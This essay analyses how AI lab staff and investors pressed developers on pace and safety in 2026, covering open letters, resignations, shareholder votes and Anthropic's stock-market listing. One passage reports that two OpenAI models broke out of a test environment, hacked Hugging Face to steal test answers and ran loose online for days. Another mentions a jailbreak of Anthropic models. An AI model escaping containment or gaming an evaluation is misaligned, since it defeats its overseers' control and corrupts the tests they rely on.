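In May, DeepMind staff in Britain asked Google to recognise two unions. Lovely reported that the staff had voted to unionise, but DeepMind denied this in Morningstar's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use*. The staff wanted an independent ethics body and the right to refuse projects on moral grounds. They were considering "research strikes" if Google did not agree. During these strikes, they would keep making small updates to Gemini but hold back anything likely to improve it much.

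This campaign came closer to pressing for safety than the letters about military contracts had, because an ethics body could strengthen oversight of Google's AI and a research strike would slow Gemini's development. But the strikers meant to avoid detection, and managers have no reason to concede anything to a strike they don't notice, even if it delays a model.

*Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Liguori used sick leave and holiday to stop working the day after Google announced the contract. She resigned in October, as did Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher who told the BBC that Google's oversight was too weak both for military AI and for developing superintelligence safely. Google replied that it reviews such contracts against its AI principles and gives staff safe ways to raise concerns.

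### Asking government to make a slowdown possible

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. A week later, on 28 July, employees of several AI developers published *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI does the research that produces better AI.

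A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved that day, in *Pacing the Frontier*, had 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By 2 August the list had 1,324, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed.

The signatories wanted the option of a pause later, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories also did not threaten to stop work if the government or their employers did nothing.

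Signing the letter was unlikely to anger most of the signatories' employers, since OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording. About 24 percent of the first day's signatories were anonymous. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported that about half of those who signed *We Will Not Be Divided* had withheld their names. People hide their names for many reasons, but the gap is what one would expect if staff were more afraid to oppose their employers than to agree with them.

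The signatories were also a small part of the workforce. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes estimates that 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google's AI staff signed. The estimates use staff numbers from LinkedIn, which are rough. By comparison, 97 percent of OpenAI's employees signed the 2023 letter. The July signatories included many senior researchers whom a company would struggle to replace, but they had not offered to withhold anything.

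None of this makes the signatories insincere. In the blog post *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, Google engineer O'Callahan (2026) rejects the charge that they wanted to hype their products or capture regulators, and gives this reason for signing: "I agree with the statement." Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that the letter played down the chance of human extinction. Mowshowitz defended the mild wording as necessary to get so many signatures.

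The signatories also had a good reason not to threaten their employers, because a developer that slows down alone mostly gives its lead to rivals. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, concluded that "we must coordinate to slow down". On this reasoning, a polite request to a government may do more good than a strike, even though the signatories gave up little by making it.

This argument works well against a strike at one company, but less well against a threat that covers several. Researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could promise to stop automating AI research once 200 people at each company had made the same promise. Nobody would risk much before then, and none of the three companies would have to slow down alone. The plan would still leave out Chinese developers and Elon Musk's xAI, which Mowshowitz noticed was missing from the July list. But the list shows that staff at competing companies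 can find one another and agree on a text.

Staff could also have demanded safety measures that hardly affect a company's lead. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reports that OpenAI's models were loose on the internet for several days before the company realised. Better monitoring of tests would barely have slowed OpenAI relative to its rivals, and its staff were in a position to insist on it.

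It is hard to say which later events the letter caused. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training while they investigated how their models had escaped. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, attributes the pauses partly to growing concern among staff, but Altman said that the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause. On 28 August, a month after the letter, OpenAI began training a model much more powerful than any it had released.

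Members of Congress introduced bills that summer to let the government suspend dangerous AI development and to require shutdown controls. The letter may have helped their case, but the Hugging Face break-in would have been a strong argument anyway. Amodei's call for legislation and the voluntary White House accord came in September. The signatories asked for government support, and a company can back that request without changing its own plans. OpenAI also signed a letter organised by Microsoft in favour of models that anyone can download, which are harder to control once released.

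### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon signed *Pacing the Frontier* while working at Anthropic. He resigned publicly about six weeks later, in early September. He had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". He thought that OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were racing anyway because they trusted no one else to get there first. He urged other researchers to "call for different conditions" instead of quietly carrying on with their work.

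Two colleagues agreed with much of this and stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, estimated a more than 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, and said the company had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that developers keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

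Coxon resigned shortly before Anthropic's planned stock-market listing, though how much equity he lost, if any, is not public. Resigning was a larger sacrifice than signing the July letter, but there is no sign that many colleagues followed him. Anthropic later delayed its next training run and promised to admit outside evaluators, but nobody has shown that his resignation influenced either decision.

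In 2023, OpenAI's board could keep its staff by giving in to their demands. Coxon, Turner and Liguori, however, had all decided to leave, and their employers could not get them back by changing course. Their criticism could still persuade others to act.

| Action | Demand | Who took part | Cost to them | What employers did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven protest, 2018 | End a Pentagon contract | Thousands at Google | Several resigned | Google let the contract lapse |
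| *A Right to Warn*, 2024 | Freedom to criticise companies over risks | 13 current and former staff | Possible harm to careers | OpenAI had already dropped its threat to equity |
| *We Will Not Be Divided*, 2026 | Refuse mass surveillance and autonomous killing | Nearly 1,000 at Google and OpenAI | Some risk; about half hid their names | Both signed contracts; OpenAI promised changes |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | Government help to make a joint slowdown possible | 1,324 at several developers | Very little | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |
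| Coxon's resignation, 2026 | More responsible development | One, with public support from two colleagues | His job | No known change |

No group of staff in these cases publicly threatened to stop work unless their company delayed a model. We would expect this if staff use their leverage to serve their equity. We would also expect it if staff believe that only governments can set the pace, because they would then see no use in their company slowing down alone. We can't tell from the record which explanation is better.

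### Whether the cautious people are leaving

Resignations also change who is left to object. Fletcher and Khan find that people who leave OpenAI tend to be safety-minded, while commercially minded staff stay or come back. Three researchers who had left to help found the start-up Thinking Machines returned to OpenAI together in January 2026.

The July signatures fit this pattern, since Anthropic's staff were about three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's. But Anthropic's chief executive had signed and OpenAI's had not, which could also explain much of the difference. If cautious people have been moving from OpenAI to Anthropic, the effect on the whole industry depends on which company's pace the others follow.

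Some cautious people join AI developers rather than leave them. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment research, joined the company's board and safety committee in the week of Coxon's resignation. Christiano warned that building superintelligence without better alignment would mean permanently losing control of it. Members of that committee can help stop a release, which staff cannot do by resigning.

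Turner doubts that insiders achieve much by holding influential positions. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, wanted a say in decisions when he sold the company to Google, yet the Pentagon contract had no binding limits. Turner asks when insiders' influence would matter if it didn't matter then, though he concedes that Hassabis may have prevented something worse. An insider might also have more influence over a dangerous model than over a military contract, because the evidence might be clearer and the government might be on the insider's side. Still, colleagues have less reason to listen to an insider they know will never leave.

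It is unclear how much caution remains inside the companies. Marks wrote that many staff at AI developers "desperately want to slow down", according to The Washington Times (2026), and that senior people are generally the most worried. He is well placed to know, but he works on safety and may hear more from people who share his concerns. In the 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers that Nolan cites, a typical respondent saw a 5 percent chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad. The survey is four years old, covered the whole field, and did not measure what respondents would give up to reduce the risk.

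No representative survey of AI developers' own staff seems to be public. The most useful survey would anonymously ask staff whether they would stop work on a dangerous model if most of their colleagues did, and whether they would if researchers at rival companies stopped too. If many said yes only to the second question, fear of losing the race would be holding them back, and a joint pledge or a law could lead staff to push considerably harder for safety. If few said yes to either, their equity or disagreement about the danger would more likely explain their reluctance.

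Lovely argues that AI workers should use their leverage soon, because they are building the systems that will replace them. Lovely thinks workers can influence whether their employers sign a Pentagon contract, but does not expect them to stop the companies from automating AI research, since that is what the companies want most.

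## What investors have pressed for, and Anthropic's stock-market listing

AI workers usually publish their demands, but investors put theirs in contracts or raise them in private, so outsiders learn of only some of investors' demands. The known ones mostly concern returns, control of the company and trouble with the government, and rarely how carefully a developer tests its models.

### The money OpenAI might have had to give back

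In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from a group led by Thrive Capital, at a valuation of $157 billion. It told these investors that it would become a more traditional for-profit company within two years, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

Accounts differ on what would have happened if it hadn't. Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024) reported that investors could ask for their money back. According to ITPro's *OpenAI just raised $6.6bn in funding, but it drove a hard bargain*, only some of them could take back funds or renegotiate. The Peak, a business newsletter, relayed a New York Times report that the investment would turn into debt. All three could be right if investors had different terms, or if the debt was a way to repay them gradually.

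Any of these outcomes would have hurt OpenAI. It expected to lose about $5 billion that year, so it could hardly have repaid $6.6 billion without finding new investors while the old ones were leaving.

That never happened, because OpenAI finished its restructuring in October 2025, nearly a year before this deadline, though only two months before SoftBank's. The company had said in December 2024 that investors "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness", Fortune (2024) reported. Investors got ordinary shares without profit caps, but the nonprofit kept control.

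The reported terms count as pressure toward speed because OpenAI's original plan for satisfying investors would have removed an overseer, though none of the terms dealt with testing or release dates. Thrive also had an option to invest another $1 billion in 2025 at the old valuation if OpenAI reached a revenue goal. If the company had doubled in value by then, Thrive would have paid $1 billion for shares worth $2 billion, so it had good reason to want OpenAI to reach the goal.

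OpenAI made demands too, asking these investors not to fund its rivals. A developer that many people want to invest in has leverage over each of them, and an investor that insisted on unwelcome terms could have been replaced.

### Anthropic's investors and the Pentagon

Anthropic's investors had more to worry about in early 2026, during the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic had just raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation. The Pentagon contract was worth only about $200 million, roughly 1 percent of annual revenue. But Anthropic earned about 80 percent of its revenue from business customers, and many might have had to drop its products if the government labelled it a supply-chain risk.

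Anthropic's investors lobbied both sides in its dispute with the Pentagon. Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) reported that Amodei had discussed the dispute with Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and that the venture capital firms Lightspeed and Iconiq were in touch with Anthropic's executives. Other investors called their contacts in the Trump administration. They told Anthropic that they supported it and wanted a settlement. Some were annoyed that Amodei had antagonised officials, and one person briefed on the talks called it "an ego and diplomacy problem". Reuters reported no threat to withhold money.

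Anthropic's investors disagreed about its dispute with the Pentagon. Mathews (2026) interviewed six of them for *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*. Jacques Tohme of the firm Amerocap disagreed with Anthropic's position. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected it but thought the company had to be realistic about what America's adversaries were doing. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital expected the dispute to help Anthropic commercially and said Amodei had done the right thing even if it didn't.

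These were mostly small investors among some 270, and the largest had far more influence. *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026) described the company's best-known backers as silent. Jassy declined to take Anthropic's side when the dispute came up in a meeting with the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. An industry group that includes Amazon and Nvidia wrote to the Pentagon with concerns about the label, but the letter didn't name Anthropic.

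Some investors told Reuters that Amodei could not be seen to capitulate without alienating a core group of employees, along with customers who had come to Anthropic because of his stance. This is unusually direct evidence that staff leverage can restrain investors. Investors did not need a threat from staff to expect that capitulating would upset some employees enough to damage the company, and they took this into account.

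Anthropic kept its limits and went to court. By October it was asking a full federal appeals court to reconsider a 2–1 ruling on the label (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). Its annualised revenue (recent revenue projected over a year) still rose from about $19 billion in early March to more than $65 billion by the end of July.

The investors therefore never had to choose between a principle and a large loss. The dispute was also about military use, so it does not show how they would react if Anthropic held back a profitable model for more testing.

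### An investor that raised an alarm

In June 2026 an investor helped bring about restrictions on two models Anthropic had just released, Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted customers. According to Masnick, who writes for the technology blog Techdirt, Anthropic's investor Amazon told the US government about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The government imposed export controls, and Anthropic shut off access to both models.

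The result counts as pressure toward safety, since it interrupted a release that Amazon's warning suggested was risky. Amazon got it by going to the government, which could restrict the models whether or not Anthropic agreed, rather than by threatening to withhold chips or money. This fits the view that only governments can set the pace of AI development, though it also shows that a well-informed investor can help them notice a problem.

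Amazon's motive is less clear. It distributes Anthropic's models through its cloud business, so a security failure could have hurt its customers. It also develops competing models, so it may also have had a competitive motive. Neither motive would make the warning wrong, but an investor that spoke up to protect its customers this time might keep quiet when a warning would cost it sales.

Some people invested in Anthropic because it was cautious. One told Mathews about a 2023 dinner where Amodei was visibly frightened as he described the dangers of AI. This investor believed language models would never succeed unless people could trust them. Many early investors also had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. They helped Anthropic get started, but a company that later needs tens of billions of dollars has to raise most of it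 from people with other priorities.

### Shareholder votes at Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta

Shareholders in a listed American company can ask for a vote on a proposal at the annual meeting. The vote is usually advisory, so the board can ignore the proposal even if it passes.

The strongest support for an AI proposal came in 2024, when shareholders at Meta and Alphabet voted on proposals about the risk of generative AI spreading false information. Open MIC's *2024 Shareholder Votes Send Strong Message to Meta and Alphabet* put support at 56.3 percent of independent votes at Meta and 45.7 percent at Alphabet. These figures exclude the founders' special shares, which carry ten votes each.

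Support has since fallen. AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta won an average of 21.4 percent of all votes in 2024, 9.8 percent in 2025 and 7.6 percent in 2026, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote. Part of the fall may come from a different mix of proposals, because shareholders filed a record number in 2026. Support barely changed when the same request came up in both 2025 and 2026. A proposal about the risks of using other people's data to train AI got 9.9 percent and then 10.2 percent at Meta, and 12.4 percent and then 12.3 percent at Alphabet.

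These totals understate support among other shareholders because the founders hold most of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg controls 60.8 percent of the votes at Meta, and Alphabet's founders control 52.9 percent there. If they opposed the data proposal, at least 26 percent of the remaining votes at each company must have supported it, but it would have failed even if every other shareholder had voted for it. All ten shareholder proposals at Alphabet failed in 2026. One of them, to give every share a single vote, won 31 percent. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) estimates that it would have won 96 percent without the ten-vote shares.

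Microsoft's founders have no such control, and AI proposals have won more support there, though none has passed. A version of the data proposal won 36.19 percent, according to *MICROSOFT CORPORATION*, an entry in the resolution list of the investor network PRI. Shareholders rejected three proposals about AI risks to the business at the 2024 meeting, GeekWire reported. In December 2025, a proposal for a report on whether customers such as armies were misusing Microsoft's AI and cloud services won more than 26 percent. Shareholders will vote on a similar request on 8 December 2026. According to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), its sponsors hold more than $300 million in shares, up from $80 million the year before, though that is still a tiny part of a company worth trillions.

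Most of these proposals asked for a report, and none described here asked a company to lengthen its tests or delay a model. The closest was a 2026 proposal at Alphabet to make the board's audit committee formally responsible for overseeing AI. It got 3.7 percent of the vote, or about 8 percent of the votes that the founders did not control. Glass Lewis thinks investors are reluctant to overrule a board unless someone has identified a clear problem and a sensible solution. Some investors may also have doubted that an audit committee was the right body to oversee AI.

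Most diversified investors didn't use these votes to ask for more caution, even though doing so would have cost them almost nothing and, in theory, they should worry about harm to the other companies they own.

Investors may get fewer chances to press companies through shareholder proposals. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, stopped reviewing companies' requests to leave proposals off the ballot for the 2026 season. Amazon tried to exclude seven that year and none reached a vote, whereas four of the twelve it tried to exclude in 2025 did. By September 2026 the SEC was moving to end federal oversight of shareholder proposals, though Microsoft promised to keep accepting them through 2027, according to *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (Holloway, 2026).

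### What Anthropic sold and who bought it

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company raised a record $81.3 billion from the public offering and another $26 billion from a private sale, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The total came to nearly $120 billion, including extra shares that the banks running the sale could buy. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion after fees and payments to existing shareholders who sold stock.

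All seven private buyers were technology companies: Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, notes that five of them already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Broadcom also offers to lend Anthropic money to pay its equipment rent. If Anthropic slowed down, Broadcom could lose as a supplier, a lender and a shareholder.

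Neither the private buyers' new shares nor the much larger holdings of Amazon (14.6 percent of the company) and Google (13.4 percent) carry a vote on general matters. Suppliers' leverage comes from their contracts, which set the conditions for further financing and the consequences if Anthropic misses a rent payment. Zinner cautions that a supplier with these rights has not necessarily used them to pressure the company.

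The private sale left two suppliers with less money to withhold. Google had promised up to $20 billion of financing, subject to conditions. It bought about $10 billion of shares, which reduced its remaining promise to $10 billion. AMD had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic received and installed its chips, but it paid half of that at the listing. Anthropic therefore received $12.5 billion without first having to meet the conditions that would otherwise have applied.

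The listing also made the staff rich on paper. NPR put the combined holdings of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at an estimated $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each. If that total includes the seven co-founders, who each own more than $20 billion, the other employees have at most about $17 million each on average, and recent recruits probably have much less.

Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings on the first day. Someone with $17 million in shares could have sold $1.7 million worth, leaving $15.3 million still dependent on the share price.

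### Who can remove the trustees

People who buy Anthropic's ordinary shares get very little control. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a special share with 50.1 percent of the general vote and no right to profits, and all the ordinary shares together have the other 49.9 percent. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, points out that selling more stock does not dilute the founders' majority. Anthropic wanted this arrangement partly to protect its leaders from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*.

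The general vote fills only three of the seven seats on the board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four, but Zinner mentions an additional approval requirement for one of them, so the trustees may have a free choice over only three. In its registration statement, Anthropic describes the trustees as financially disinterested people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. They choose their own successors and serve one-year terms that they can renew indefinitely. One of the five trustee positions was vacant at the time of the listing.

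The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. If they thought a model was dangerous, they could advise the company to hold it back, but they could force a delay only through the directors they had elected or by replacing them. Replacing directors during a dispute over an imminent release would be drastic, so the trust's influence depends mostly on which directors it elects long before any dispute.

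The Long-Term Benefit Trust's power has grown since Anthropic first described it in 2023. The original plan let the trustees elect an increasing number of directors over time (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). Anthropic's final prospectus for investors in the listing confirms that the trustees now elect a majority.

The listing also changed who can end the trust. Before it, a large enough majority of stockholders could do so, though the full terms were not public. Fried and Reiter welcomed this "kill switch" as a protection for investors. NPR reports that ending the trust now takes the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights.

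Ending the trust has therefore become harder if even one founder objects, and probably easier if none does. Outside investors can no longer end it without the founders. The founders, if united, would need only a majority of the vote, where the old terms required a supermajority.

A lone founder's veto could matter a great deal. If each of the seven founders had an independent 10 percent chance of refusing, there would be about a 52 percent chance that at least one refused. But they have worked together for years and would discuss the decision, so they would probably all agree or several would refuse together.

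In NPR's article, Tallarita imagines a dispute over whether to hold back a very advanced model for a couple of months of extra tests. He worries that the founders and employees might "basically ally against the trustee" and neutralise the trust's control. This would resemble the revolt at OpenAI, except that Anthropic's founders and employees could use a legal procedure instead of threatening a mass resignation.

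Such an alliance might need more votes than the staff have. At the company's value of about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, $232 billion of stock is roughly 13 percent of the company, or about 18 percent of the voting shares, which exclude Amazon's and Google's. The founders and staff would then have to win over many other shareholders. This wouldn't be hard if the delay was hurting the share price, but it would take time and happen in public. NPR does not specify whether the founders' own 50.1 percent counts toward the majority. If it does, they could end the trust without anyone's help.

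Tallarita's warning also depends on the founders siding with growth. They left OpenAI partly because they wanted more caution, so they might side with the trustees instead. But the trustees would give little protection against the founders if they could prevail only with the founders' support.

### Whether the money makes caution easier

Amodei promised at the opening ceremony that the listing would change nothing about safety. He said Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and under human control, and would "not bend to either business nor political pressure". He argued that greater financial strength only made the company more determined to do the right thing.

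There is a good argument for the promise. A start-up about to run out of money may have to release a model early to impress its next investors, but a company with more than $100 billion of new cash doesn't. If Anthropic delayed a model for two months and lost 10 percent of its revenue in that time, the delay would cost about $1.1 billion, based on third-quarter revenue of $17 billion. That is 1 percent of what it raised. Investors who dislike the delay can sell their shares to somebody else, but they can't take their money back from Anthropic or vote the founders out.

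Staff are also freer to object or resign now that they don't have to wait for a tender offer to sell their stock. An engineer who has sold $1.7 million of stock can afford to do either.

The opposite argument is that with a daily share price, shareholders see losses from a delay immediately. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, expected a listing to pressure both companies to grow even faster. Tallarita told NPR that if Anthropic makes safety decisions that hurt profits, "the stock price will react", giving private investors reasons to press the company. Investors may see a two-month delay as a sign that a rival is catching up. If that belief lowered the value of a $1 trillion company by 5 percent, shareholders would lose $50 billion on paper, more than 40 times the lost revenue in the example. The employee with $15.3 million in unsold shares would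 lose about $765,000.

The second argument is weaker than it would be at most listed companies, where shareholders can punish a chief executive by voting for new directors. At Anthropic, a low share price would have to put pressure on management in other ways. Staff might complain that their wealth was shrinking, recruits might prefer a rival whose stock was rising, and the company would raise less money if it later sold more shares. Only the last of these depends on investors. The listing may therefore have shifted influence toward the staff, who can now see daily how a decision has affected their savings.

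Share prices give a little evidence of how investors view a slowdown. Global AI-related shares fell on Monday 14 September, after Amodei published his essay on pacing AI (Randall, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*). Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, doubted that investors would necessarily mind. He said they would have reason to worry only if the companies were "genuine" and stopped buying computing power and training models, which the companies were not proposing to do. If he is right, investors will tolerate warnings about AI as long as the companies don't cut back in response.

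Two months later, investors still bought more than $80 billion of Anthropic's shares, knowing that a trust could elect most of the board and that the chief executive wanted legal limits on the pace of AI. They may have accepted some delay as a condition of investing, or expected that it would never happen.

Money can also change who works at a company and how they treat one another. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told NPR that so many new multimillionaires would "raise the temperature and egos and sense of stakes". Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that even before the listing the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. A spokesperson responded that Anthropic remained true to its vision of putting safety and people at the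 centre. People who join a company worth a trillion dollars may care less about its founding mission than people who joined when it had no product, even if its shares never trade.

### Nearly $900 billion in promises

Anthropic has less freedom than its cash suggests, because it has promised to spend much more than it holds. Its future commitments total about $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to a securities filing in early November. Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year, and at that rate the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue.

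Nobody expects revenue to stay at that rate. If it doubled every year from $68 billion, Anthropic would take in more than $895 billion within four years. But the company has to pay for staff, taxes and other expenses as well as its suppliers. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicted that the company would spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience while it burned through billions of dollars.

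The payments are spread over many years. About $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. The $117 billion from the listing would cover about 20 months of payments at that year's rate. With the $131 billion Anthropic already had, it would cover about three and a half years, without counting any revenue.

Anthropic can therefore afford a delay of a few months now. It would be in much more trouble if growth stopped for several years, since its bills would keep draining its cash. It can hold back one model and still meet these commitments, but it probably couldn't meet them if it stopped building more powerful models, unless the existing ones sold extremely well or suppliers agreed to new terms.

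The commitments can also make a delay expensive. Anthropic orders computing capacity long before it expects to use it, and if a new model is late, the company still has to pay for the servers that were meant to run it. It could use some of them for safety tests or to serve customers with older models, but managers with billions of dollars of idle equipment will be under pressure to find a profitable use for it.

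Much of this pressure comes from commitments Anthropic chose to make. Randall cites a report that it agreed to $517 billion of computing purchases in the 11 months to August 2026. Each new long-term contract makes it harder for Anthropic to keep a promise to take as long as necessary, even if it has good reasons to sign them. It might answer that it needs the capacity to stay near the front of the field, where it can influence other developers, and that suppliers would sell to a rival if it waited.

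### OpenAI puts off its own listing

In June 2026, OpenAI had also filed preliminary papers for a listing. In an interview published on 12 September, the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman said that going public now would be "ill-advised", which pushed OpenAI's listing back to 2027 at the earliest. He also agreed that the industry should pace its development to give society time to adapt.

OpenAI's decision to postpone its listing may have put caution ahead of money, since a private company can delay a model without an immediate fall in its share price. But companies postpone listings for many reasons, including weak markets and accounts that aren't ready for public inspection, and Altman did not promise that OpenAI would slow down while it waited.

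OpenAI also faces investor pressure as a private company, because it still has to raise very large sums from a few investors, any of whom could ask for special terms as the 2024 investors did. Each of them has much more influence than any one of the many shareholders in a listed company. Whether this is worse for safety than being listed depends on what those few investors want.

### Decisions that would reveal the listing's effect

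Anthropic had already delayed some training and paused releases before it went public, so observers can compare its later behaviour with that record. The next good test will come when it has a profitable model ready, its own staff or outside evaluators want more time, and a rival is already selling something similar. Holding the model back for months would be strong evidence that Anthropic is keeping Amodei's promise. Releasing it on time would be harder to interpret, because the evaluators' concerns might have been minor.

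Release dates could reveal smaller effects. A listed company reports its results every quarter, and managers might rush out a model in the weeks before a report to give investors good news. If Anthropic's releases began to cluster in those weeks, and OpenAI's did not while it remained private, the listing would be a likely cause. Distinguishing this pattern from chance would take several years of releases, and OpenAI may not stay private that long.

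Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Shortening that wait after a bad quarter would suggest that investors or staff had prevailed. So would trying to end the trust, or quietly replacing sceptical trustees with more agreeable ones. The trustees could show their independence by electing a director the founders had opposed.

New computing contracts would also indicate whether Anthropic expects to stop if a model looks dangerous. A company that seriously planned to stop would want the right to postpone deliveries and payments if testing ran long. Suppliers would charge for that right, and the price Anthropic agreed to would be a fair measure of how much it valued being able to delay.

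As staff become free to sell more shares, it will also be easier to compare how those who sell and those who keep theirs respond to a risky release. If wealthy employees leave silently, Anthropic will have lost people who were financially secure enough to object.
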